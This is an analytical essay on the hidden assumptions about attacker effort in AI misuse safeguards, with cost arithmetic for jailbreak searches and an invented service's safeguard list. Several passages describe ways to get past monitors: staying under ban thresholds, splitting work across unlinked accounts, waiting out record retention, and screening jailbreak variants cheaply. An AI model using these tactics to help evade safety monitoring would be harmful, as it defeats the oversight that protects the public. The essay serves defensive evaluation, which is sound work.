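# Hidden assumptions about attacker effort in AI safety monitors: how to find and test them

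## How attacker effort became part of AI safeguards

Companies that offer language models to the public add safeguards that make it harder to use the models to build weapons or break into computer networks. A determined person can get past many of these safeguards, but companies still rely on them because getting past them takes work, and many attackers will lack the time, money or skill to finish. This reasoning rests on an effort assumption, which is a belief, stated or not, that an attack must use at least a certain amount of some resource. Effort assumptions are often reasonable, but they are easy to leave unwritten, and a safeguard that depends on one gets weaker when the resource becomes easier to obtain, even if the safeguard itself doesn't change.

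### What the safeguards do

A monitor is any person or program that reviews use of an AI system and can flag, block or report it. Automated monitors usually contain a classifier, a model that scores a message, reply or whole conversation for harm. The company picks a threshold, and the monitor acts on anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises the false block rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard refuses.

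Monitors differ in how much input they use. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's report on its member companies' practices, lists user queries, model responses, conversation history and past interactions as possible inputs. Some classifiers process each message separately. A stateful monitor stores earlier requests and evaluates them together, which gives it some chance of detecting decomposition, the splitting of a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. This only helps if the monitor can connect the requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that classifiers built by prompting a language model tend to miss harmful work when someone divides it into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts.

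When a monitor flags something, the company can block the reply, end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, contact the police. Human reviewers judge ambiguous cases better than programs do, but they are slow, and a company cannot easily hire enough to read everything.

A rate limit caps how many requests an account may make in a given period, which slows every user down regardless of what they ask. An account ban shuts out one account, typically after a monitor has flagged it. To continue, the attacker has to open a new account, which could require a new email address or a verified identity document.

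These safeguards are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it should refuse. A single jailbroken answer is often of little use, since a serious harmful project needs many correct answers in a row. The larger worry is a universal jailbreak, which can be reused for most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. Davies (2025) compares it to a recipe that anyone can follow to get harmful and accurate information consistently, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute.

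Researchers define "universal" jailbreaks differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if more than 75% of attempts with it succeed in at least one domain. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers that guard a language model, testers had to find a strategy that worked on all eight target questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half the score of an answer from the same model without safeguards. The times needed to find a universal jailbreak under these two definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

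### When a breakable defence is good enough

Security engineers have long accepted defences that they know how to break. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of this idea, under the name "work factor", in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A designer compares the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker, and the mechanism is good enough if it would take more effort than the attacker is willing to spend.

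Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. It might be adequate against somebody who has to type each guess at a terminal, because trying them all at one guess every ten seconds would take about 53 days without sleep. Somebody with a computer that tries a million passwords a second can make the same guesses in less than half a second, because each one takes far less effort.

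Saltzer and Schroeder thought their own principle applied only imperfectly to computers. Although it is possible to count passwords, nobody can count the ways to defeat a complicated system. An attacker may be waiting for a hardware fault or looking for a programmer's mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long either will take. Language models present much the same problem. There is no list of all possible jailbreaks, so nobody can calculate how long it will take to find one. Testers have to search and time themselves, and even if one team searches for a long time, the next may find a jailbreak sooner.

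How much effort is enough also depends on what the attacker gains. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), European guidance on certifying smartcards, illustrates this with two cases. If a card holds only its own keys and the operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is useless. But an attack that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the card holds keys for the whole system.

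The effort of attacking an AI system can be measured in turns, tokens, queries, accounts, elapsed time, money and skill. A turn, the natural unit in a conversation, is one message and its reply. A token is a fragment of text, and providers commonly bill by the token. A query is a single request to the system, whether or not it belongs to a longer conversation. Skill is probably the hardest to count. Attackers can trade some of these for others. For example, money buys accounts, extra accounts save time, and a good tool lets a novice do what used to need an expert. A safeguard that seems to take many hours to defeat may therefore cost an attacker little money.

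### Three distinctions between costs

A figure such as "this attack costs $2,000" leaves out most of what a defender needs to know. It doesn't show which costs the attacker pays once and which per attempt, which ones the attacker can pay in parallel, or who pays.

Smartcard evaluators rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. The ENISA guidance defines "identification" as the effort of creating an attack and demonstrating it on one device, and "exploitation" as the effort of repeating it on another device using written instructions. Evaluators score each phase for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the device, access to it and equipment, then add the points. Taking more than a month scores 5 points for time in the identification phase and 8 in the exploitation phase. The heavier weight on exploitation makes sense, since a slow discovery happens only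 once, while slow repetition delays every later attacker. If the discovery exposes a master key common to all the cards, the exploitation phase scores no points.

The guidance assumes that whoever finds an attack shares it fully with others, though it notes that rival criminal groups may not. For language models, the closest equivalent to those shared instructions is a universal jailbreak, but it may not stay effective. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely.

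**One-off cost and cost per use.** If an attacker pays F once and c for each use, then n uses cost F + cn. Suppose a jailbreak for a chat service costs $2,000 to find and $1 in fees per use. One harmful answer then costs $2,001, while a thousand cost $3,000, or $3 each.

Suppose the company can choose between two improvements. It can make the jailbreak ten times harder to find, which raises F to $20,000, or it can ban the account after every use, which adds the price of a new account (say, $20) to c.

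| Invented service | 1 harmful answer | 1,000 harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | $2,001 | $3,000 |
| Finding costs ten times as much | $20,001 | $21,000 |
| Ban after every use | $2,021 | $23,000 |

The two improvements help about equally against someone who wants a thousand answers, but the bans do almost nothing against someone who needs only one. This distinction between one-off and repeated effort only partly overlaps with the distinction between finding a jailbreak and reusing it. Finding one takes many attempts, each requiring its own effort, and someone who reuses a known jailbreak may still need to make a one-off effort, such as getting through an identity check.

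A thousand one-minute tries take almost 17 hours if an attacker runs them one after another, but only 10 minutes if the attacker runs 100 at a time. If the service charges by the query, the total fee is the same either way. Running tries in parallel therefore defeats a safeguard that relies on long waits, but not one that relies on fees.

Some work can't be done in parallel. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tries have to come in order because each depends on the result of the one before. Those take 100 minutes however many machines the attacker owns, and the other 900, split across 100 machines, add 9 minutes, for a total of 109. The messages in a 30-turn conversation also have to come in order, since each responds to the last reply, but one person can run 100 such conversations at once unless the service prevents it. A rate limit of one request a minute per account stretches 1,000 tries to 17 hours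 only for an attacker with one account.

### From password lockouts to query detectors

Password systems offer a clear example of assumptions about attacker effort. In *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards agency NIST tells operators to disable a password or other login method after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account. NIST explains that 100 guesses at a six-digit code have roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that a much lower cap would lock out more legitimate users, who would then need account recovery.

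The cap on guesses doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen the stored passwords and can test many guesses at once on private machines, where nobody counts them. For that case, NIST requires password hashing, which scrambles each stored password in a way that deliberately makes every guess take some computation. Operators should set that amount of computation as high as is practical and raise it over time as computers get faster. More safeguards should come with instructions like these for keeping their assumptions about attacker effort up to date.

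The same thinking reached machine learning through image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person would still label it correctly, but the classifier gets it wrong. An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier can make one by submitting many slightly different versions of a picture and watching the labels. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual number of queries between a thousand and a million. Defenders decided to look for these long runs of near-identical pictures because they are easy to spot.

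Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first such detector for adversarial examples. It keeps each account's recent queries, and the service cancels the account if a new query is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar ones. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. They measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would lose while producing one adversarial example, and did not claim that the detector made attacks impossible. They stated that this measure assumes "some practical cost associated with creating each account". An attacker would lose more than 200 accounts with standard attacks, and 97 with the best attack they could design against their own detector.

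They then asked how much time or money an attacker would need to stay on one account without ever triggering the detector, assuming the attacker knew in advance which queries would trigger it. If the service kept queries for 100 hours, the best attack would take 97 × 100 hours, or more than a year. If it kept the last 10,000 queries instead, the attack would cost about $1,500 in fees, compared with about $20 without a detector.

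These figures hold only for an attacker who uses a single account. Spread over 97 detections, $1,500 comes to about $15 each. If a new account costs less than that, it is cheaper for the attacker to accept the bans and pay for 97 accounts plus the original $20. Using many accounts also shortens the year of waiting. Chen and colleagues' defence is therefore sound for a service that requires a valid credit card, but much weaker for one that gives accounts away.

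Li and colleagues assumed an attacker with many accounts and internet addresses, enough resources for millions of queries, and the persistence to continue after each ban. Their detector compares each new query with all stored queries, regardless of which account sent them. It caught most of the attacks they tried within two to six queries, and one type within 40 on average. When the service rejected every query the detector flagged, the attack success rate fell to 0%, compared with 78% to 100% under the 2019 detector.

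This removed the assumption about accounts, but others remained. The service would wipe its records every day or two, which helps a patient attacker. More importantly, the design worked only if attack queries resembled one another, which Li and colleagues regarded as fundamental to this kind of attack.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) still cites the reduction to 0%, but later papers report weaknesses in the detectors. According to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), detectors that compare queries in pairs are vulnerable to attacks designed to evade them and raise false alarms when harmless queries look alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that known attacks bypass Blacklight, and that a detector like it may flag innocent pictures, such as stills from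 a security camera.

The 2019 and 2020 teams both tested their detectors against attacks tailored to defeat them, and the detectors held up, so it would be unfair to blame careless testing. But the tests covered only attacks the teams could think of, and the number of similar queries an attack seemed to need depended on the attacks known at the time.

Defenders of language models have inherited the accounts, stored histories and thresholds, but their detection problem is harder because two requests that serve the same harmful plan may have no words in common. They have also made effort a prominent measure of safety. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* cites how long the institute's red team, people authorised to attack a system to test it, took to find a universal jailbreak. Davies reports that this time rose from about 10 minutes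 for one model to over seven hours for another released six months later, though the team still broke every model it tested. He calls attack time a "pretty rough" metric, and the smartcard evaluators would probably agree. The seven-hour figure measures how long experts with two years of practice took to find the jailbreak. It doesn't measure how much effort the second user of that jailbreak would need, or how much of the search a hundred programs could have done at once.

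## Listing what each safeguard takes for granted

To test whether an attack still takes as much effort as a safeguard relies on, someone first has to write down how much effort that is. Public documents rarely do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post on the safeguards of its general-access model Claude Fable 5, says the classifiers make successful jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, similarly aims for attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover a universal jailbreak. Both statements may be true, but no test could show either to be false, because neither gives an amount. OpenAI may have figures that outsiders can't see, since it keeps a fuller internal report and withholds details that would help attackers.

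A usable entry in the list names an attacker, a resource, an amount and a result. For example, one entry could be that a person who has never jailbroken a model, working alone on one paid account, needs more than 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology. A red team could refute an assumption this specific in an afternoon.

The entry also needs a date, because the amounts change. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analyst firm's briefing, lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at its release in June 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the version released that November at $8 and $40. It also describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. An attack that uses a fixed number of tokens therefore became 20% cheaper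 in five months, and attackers could now pay more for speed.

### What each safeguard depends on

A classifier that scores one message at a time works only if harmful requests look harmful on their own, and if an attacker has to try many wordings before one scores below the threshold. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed that needing many attempts may not be much of a barrier. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a program that found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5, for a few hundred dollars each. The program's only feedback was whether the service had blocked each input. AISI concluded that defences that assess one interaction at a time will struggle to stop such a program, and recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across traffic.

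Anthropic has tried to make each successful wording harder to find. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes cyber classifiers that work in two stages. A small probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A separate language model then reviews anything suspicious, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. Anthropic also uses access controls, trains the model to refuse, and analyses patterns of misuse after the fact through offline monitoring.

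In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups. Prohibited uses include ransomware. High-risk dual use covers work such as writing exploits, which is useful to both criminals and the professionals who test defences. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems, and benign use includes debugging. The classifiers aim to block everything in the first two groups. They also block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones, and Anthropic calls this extra blocking the "safety margin".

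Suppose a classifier scores a harmful request 80 out of 100, and a disguise takes 15 points off. With the threshold at 70, the disguised request gets through. Lowering the threshold to 40 adds a margin, so the attacker needs a disguise worth more than 40 points, but the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70. The margin therefore depends on the assumption that large disguises take much more work to find than small ones. Anthropic's experience fits this assumption, since it believes the jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 reached only into the margin, but a universal jailbreak would cross the whole margin at once.

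Anthropic also changes the margin. It launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions, then retrained them in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the retraining cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company chose a wider cyber margin for that model because it was better at hacking, though its classifiers still raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Any such change can alter how good a disguise an attacker needs, so someone should recheck the list after each one.

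A conversation monitor reads everything so far in one conversation, so it has more evidence as the conversation gets longer. That helps only if the attacker has to keep talking. Anthropic weighted its cyber classifiers' training data toward long tasks, in which the model takes many actions with software tools, because it thinks those enable widespread abuse. OpenAI makes a similar assumption in biology. It worries less about a single answer getting past one layer because it hypothesises that an attacker would need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting" over several steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create friction. OpenAI is right to call this a hypothesis, because a test could refute it by showing that a novice can complete a stage of the work with a few good answers. That result seems more likely as models improve, since a better model may give in one reply what its predecessor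 gave in ten.

A stateful monitor, which also has access to the account's earlier requests, works if the attacker does most of the project on one account, or on linked accounts, and finishes before the records expire. OpenAI doesn't make this assumption in cybersecurity. Its threat model there includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. A testable version of the assumption includes how much extra money or time the attacker would need to avoid the monitor, for example that dividing the project among five unlinked accounts adds at least $500 or two weeks.

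A rate limit only counts requests, so it slows an attack only if the attack needs many of them and the attacker can run few accounts at once. A ban after repeated flags assumes that searching for a jailbreak triggers those flags and that a banned account takes money or effort to replace. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that when OpenAI disables an account, it may also ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. This makes replacement harder, but it works only as well as OpenAI can recognise the user, an assumption that deserves its own line in the list.

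An identity check examines a person or an organisation, usually once. For example, organisations can apply through Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. Such a check works if an attacker can't easily borrow, buy or steal a verified identity. OpenAI includes compromised trusted identities in its threat model, and it requires individual members of its programme for cyber defenders to turn on extra account security before they can use its more permissive settings. An attacker who steals a verified identity faces weaker safeguards on every request, without having to repeat the theft.

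Human reviewers see flagged cases after a delay, so review prevents harm only if the harm takes longer than the delay. Some automated monitors have the same problem. OpenAI runs one alongside GPT-6 Astra to look for harmful actions the model takes without the user's request, and warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. The assumption to test is that the fastest harmful project on the service takes longer than the slowest review.

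Patching works only if the company hears of a jailbreak before many attackers use it, and if finding a replacement takes an attacker about as much effort as finding the first. In June 2026 Anthropic was lucky that the reported way past Fable 5's safeguards came from researchers at Amazon. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also caused more false alarms in routine coding.

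AISI's attack is harder to patch because it is a general procedure that anyone with the program can run again after each fix. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed measures aimed at the procedure itself.

### Finding the assumptions that nobody wrote down

Most assumptions about attacker effort are unstated, but a reviewer can infer them from settings and test reports by asking what would have to be true of attackers for a given choice to make sense.

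Thresholds are the easiest place to start. Suppose a service bans an account after five flags in a week. An attacker who stops at four each week can collect 208 flags a year on one account without a ban, and 10,400 on 50 accounts. The threshold makes sense if finding a working attack takes more flagged tries than that, or if 50 accounts cost too much. Test reports contain thresholds too. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against attackers who get n attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Anyone who treats the largest n in such a test as good enough assumes attackers won't try more times than that.

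A monitor that looks back over a fixed period relies on the assumption that attackers won't spread their work over a longer one. Forrester reports that Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. If a monitor can use only those records, it can't connect today's request with one from six weeks ago, so an attacker gains an advantage by spreading a project over two months. Reviewers can easily miss this assumption because waiting requires no money or skill.

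A monitor may combine evidence within a single message, a conversation, an account or a whole business customer, and this unit can differ between products of the same company. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can label their traffic with an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI act against one person. If a business leaves the label out, OpenAI may be able to trace a flag only as far as the business. Some requests also carry no lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI's monitor for unrequested actions can't join them into one sequence or pause the conversation automatically. A reviewer therefore needs a separate list of assumptions for each way of reaching the model, and should expect a competent attacker to pick the one where the monitor can combine the least evidence.

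Companies often exempt testers from bans because a ban would cut the test short before it revealed much. AISI developed and ran its attack on OpenAI's classifier from accounts exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags on a standard account would likely lead to a ban. OpenAI also gave outside testers of GPT-6 Astra feedback on blocking at different stages of its safeguards, and its internal red team could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. These conditions make a jailbreak easier to find in testing than in ordinary use. Four private organisations tested GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Because they had extra access, their result is stronger evidence for the safeguards than the same failure from ordinary accounts would be.

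A successful attack from an account exempt from bans is harder to interpret, because the company can answer that a ban would have stopped it. That may be right, but the test did not include bans. Every exemption should therefore add an entry to the list of assumptions. One entry might be that the company bans a standard account before it completes 1% of this search, and that replacement accounts cost more than the attacker can spend.

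The attacker described in a safeguard's threat model probably reveals more about its assumptions than any setting does. According to AISI's notes, Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to resist less skilled people, who may have smaller query budgets, spend less time developing attacks and struggle to implement the details of AISI's method. AISI needed months of research to develop the attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The attack therefore had not disproved the assumption about skill as of February 2026. That assumption would fail if somebody packaged the attack program for others to use, because a buyer would then need little more than money for queries.

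Other documents describe different attackers. OpenAI's current biology safeguards address a novice pursuing a known pathogen, and the company is preparing for an expert pursuing a novel one. In cybersecurity it considers both well-resourced groups and smaller operations. Anthropic said it blocked so much biology on Fable 5 because of sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, and because of state weapons programmes. Those are far stronger opponents than the ones in AISI's notes. Twenty hours of work might deter a lone novice but would hardly hinder a state laboratory.

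A threat model that calls attackers "unskilled" should also state which skill they lack. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks rates hacking expertise separately from expertise with language models. An attacker may have one without the other, like a teenager who is good at jailbreaks but knows nothing about power grids. The scale also rates how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. A single leak could therefore raise a jailbreak's score on this factor from zero to full.

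Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, called "Critical Capability Levels", and sets out an approach to mitigation for them. A reviewer who knows that a model has reached such a level knows that it needs safeguards, but not how many hours or dollars an attacker should have to spend to get past them.

### A complete list for an invented service

Suppose an invented company, Pellbrook, runs a paid chat service. Its safety claim is that a person working alone with $5,000 and one month cannot get the 40 correct answers that a certain harmful project needs. The model gives such answers only to someone with a universal jailbreak or a verified research account, which switches the classifier off.

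This claim depends on some of Pellbrook's assumptions, while the others only add support. An assumption is essential if the claim would fail without the obstacle it describes, even with all the other obstacles in place. Anthropic made a similar distinction after a researcher got Fable 5 to continue despite its refusals. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that separate classifiers enforce the company's strongest protections, so overcoming the refusals doesn't disable those protections. AISI's experience supports treating refusals as the lesser obstacle, since it found jailbreaks of the main model much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers.

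| Pellbrook's safeguard | Effort assumption | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on each message | Finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 20,000 tries | Carries |
| Ban after five flags | A replacement account costs at least $20 | Carries |
| Ban after five flags (unstated) | More than 1 in 16 tries during the search raises a flag | Carries |
| Conversation monitor, active from the tenth turn | Nobody gets a correct harmful answer in fewer than ten turns | Helps |
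| Stateful monitor with 30 days of records | Dividing the project among unlinked accounts adds at least two weeks | Helps |
| Rate limit of 200 requests a day per account | One person can run at most ten accounts at once | Helps |
| Identity check for research accounts | An outsider cannot get control of a verified account for $5,000 or less | Carries |
| Human review within three days of a flag | The project takes longer than three days | Helps |
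| Patch within 14 days of a report | No working universal jailbreak circulates for as long as a day | Carries |

The first two entries are the ones Pellbrook would probably think of. If every try raises a flag, 20,000 tries use up 4,000 accounts. At $20 per account, the search costs $80,000 before query fees, which is 16 times the attacker's budget.

The third entry follows from the same arithmetic. The attacker's $5,000 buys 250 accounts, which together allow 1,250 flags. The attacker can therefore afford all 20,000 tries if at most 1 in 16 raises a flag. Pellbrook's claim depends on how often the classifier flags failed tries, which nobody had recorded.

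The rate limit does little here. Ten accounts at 200 requests a day could make 20,000 tries in ten days, well within the month. If most tries raise flags, Pellbrook bans each account long before it reaches 200 requests. The conversation monitor, the stateful monitor and human review all make the project riskier for an attacker who already has a jailbreak, but the claim would still hold without them as long as finding a jailbreak takes more resources than any attacker has.

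The patching entry reveals a gap, because an attacker can skip the 20,000 tries once a universal jailbreak is public. The 40 questions fit into one day's allowance on a single account. If the stateful monitor would notice 40 such questions together, the attacker can spread them across ten accounts for only $200. A patch that arrives two weeks after the first report comes too late. Pellbrook's claim therefore depends on nobody publishing or selling a working jailbreak, and none of its safeguards prevents this. The company could patch within hours, improve the stateful monitor enough to support the claim, or narrow the claim to attackers who have to find their own jailbreak. Whichever it chooses, a formal safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, would have to state the assumption explicitly.

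It also helps to sort the list by resource, because safeguards that rely on the same attacker cost can fail together. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make a shared failure less likely. Pellbrook's ban, rate limit and stateful monitor all get weaker when accounts get cheaper, so they are less independent than they appear. If a reseller began offering ready-made accounts at $1 each, the cost of the full search would fall from $80,000 to $4,000, within the attacker's budget, and dividing the project among ten accounts would cost $10.

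## Measuring what an attack costs

According to Pellbrook's list, finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 20,000 tries, and somebody at the company now has to check whether that is true. Researchers have measured attacks in tries, dollars, computation and hours of expert work, and Anthropic has drafted a scale that relies on judgement. Every such measurement depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard, so a different attacker, or the same one with better tools, would have produced a different number.

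### Dollars

In a study published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. For each model, they estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

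The test uses 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains. Half are technical requests for information that is dangerous whatever the user's purpose, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half are less technical but have an obviously harmful aim. This mixture makes the test stricter because a jailbreak that works on only one half cannot succeed on 75% of the goals.

The team gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, which the team calls variants. The team tested 1,000 variants that the software drew at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

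Running 1,500 variants on 360 goals and four models would take more than two million conversations, so the team screened the variants in three stages. It first ran each variant on eight goals per domain. If the variant succeeded on at least four, the team ran it on 24 new goals in that domain, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, on all 72 of the domain's goals. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75%).

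| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-chosen variants | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found below an estimated $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found below an estimated $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are the money spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI must therefore have spent roughly $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An average like this shows how common jailbreaks are among the variants, but no attacker needs 63 of them. The study's appendix estimates instead what someone would spend to find one and then stop:

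expected cost = price per query × queries per variant × variants tried × correction for duplicates

The imagined attacker tries each variant on eight goals and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. The remaining variants get a longer test, which brings the total to 103 queries each. The attacker needs that many to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, while accepting a 5% chance of approving a bad one and a 20% chance of rejecting a good one. If a share s of variants passes the first test, the average variant takes 8 + 95s queries. The number of variants tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both tests.

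Suppose a service charges 2 cents a query, 10% of variants pass the screen, and one in 40 of all variants passes both tests. The average variant takes 17.5 queries and costs 35 cents, so the attacker expects to spend $14 to find one that passes both. An attacker who skips the screen and runs all 103 queries on every variant would expect to spend about $82.

FAR.AI's real estimates show the same effect. On Grok 4.5, in the four domains where the search found anything, an attacker who screens pays $102 to $206, and one who doesn't pays $719 to $954. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ranges are $307 to $581 and $1,900 to $6,200. Assuming that the attacker wastes money by not screening therefore makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. The cost also depends on how certain the attacker needs to be. When FAR.AI varied the length of the longer test from 21 to 441 queries, the cost rose roughly in proportion,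 but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

The correction for duplicates raises the estimated cost when the working variants are all versions of one idea. If m working variants are equally reliable and each pair shares a fraction r of its techniques, the correction multiplies the cost by 1 + (m − 1)r. For ten variants that overlap by half, that is a factor of 5.5. The corrected figure is probably too high for a first jailbreak, because an attacker who draws variants at random finds a working one just as soon whether or not the working ones resemble each other. Resemblance matters later, when the provider patches one jailbreak and its near-duplicates stop working too.

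These choices can change a reader's conclusions. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names cyber as Grok 4.5's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24 per jailbreak. The appendix formula, applied to the same test results, gives $206 for cyber, which makes it the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 was jailbroken. Anyone who enters a dollar amount in a list of effort assumptions should say whether it is the average cost per jailbreak or the expected cost of the first one.

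The price covers only tokens. It excludes FAR.AI's software and the red-teamer's experience. It also excludes replacement accounts, which could be the larger expense on a service that bans people after a few flags. FAR.AI states that its figures assume an attacker who already has the software, and describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price.

The grader also missed many successful attacks. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored every answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, but nobody checked whether the answers were correct. When FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that the grader had wrongly passed only 2.3% of the failures but had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed them at random, a jailbreak that works on 90% of goals would appear to work on 69% and fall short of the bar. In biology the grader missed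 a third of the real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average.

The grader's misses probably aren't random, since ten of the red-teamer's variants met the threshold for biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, and biology is the domain where the grader was least able to recognise one. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect comparisons between models. But all the real successes in the hand-labelled sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so there is no estimate of how often the grader would miss a success against Claude or GPT.

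### What a search that finds nothing can support

If a share p of all variants works, the chance that n randomly drawn variants all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 variants, this chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on p at about 3/n when all n variants fail.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each withstood 1,000 random variants, so up to about 0.3% of variants may still work on them. In a pool of 100 million, that would be up to 300,000 jailbreaks. The result is encouraging for both models because an attacker still has to find one of these, but it is far from showing that none exist.

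FAR.AI estimates a dollar cost from zero observed successes by putting the highest plausible success rate into its formula, which gives about $14,200. This is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. At a success rate of 0.3%, the search takes 333 variants on average but has a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100.

The $14,200 figure is also of little use for judging any particular model. Models differ in price per query and in how many variants survive the screen, so the formula should give each its own bound. Yet the study reports the same figure wherever it found nothing, including for biology on Grok 4.5, and for attackers with and without a screen. The figure is best read as a measure of how far FAR.AI searched. If a search ten times as long had also found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times as high for the same models.

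Pellbrook can use the same arithmetic to plan its test. To support the claim that fewer than one try in 20,000 succeeds, it needs about 60,000 random tries without a success. Stopping after 1,000 failures wouldn't support the claim, because the true rate could still be one in 333. At five flags per account and $20 per replacement, 333 flagged tries cost an attacker about $1,300, well within the $5,000 budget in Pellbrook's safety claim.

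The bound also covers only the kind of attack in the pool. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them across so many goals would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. AISI's automated attack, which costs a few hundred dollars per jailbreak, is adaptive.

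Tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the omission can matter. According to a summary of OpenAI's safety report by Penligent, a security company, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks that testers had reported, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. FAR.AI found nothing, but it tested GPT-5.6 Sol after those fixes and with attacks that couldn't adapt, so both results can be right.

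The price of breaking the whole system doesn't show which safeguard is responsible for it, either. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59% of the requests in its own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's attacks differ from FAR.AI's, but if the model alone lets through about four in ten, the classifiers around it are probably responsible for much of FAR.AI's result of zero. A reviewer who has listed the classifiers as an essential assumption would want to test them separately.

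### Computation

Dollar figures change whenever a provider changes its prices. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs. The count covers everything the attack runs, including the target model, any second model that rewrites the prompts, and the model that judges the answers.

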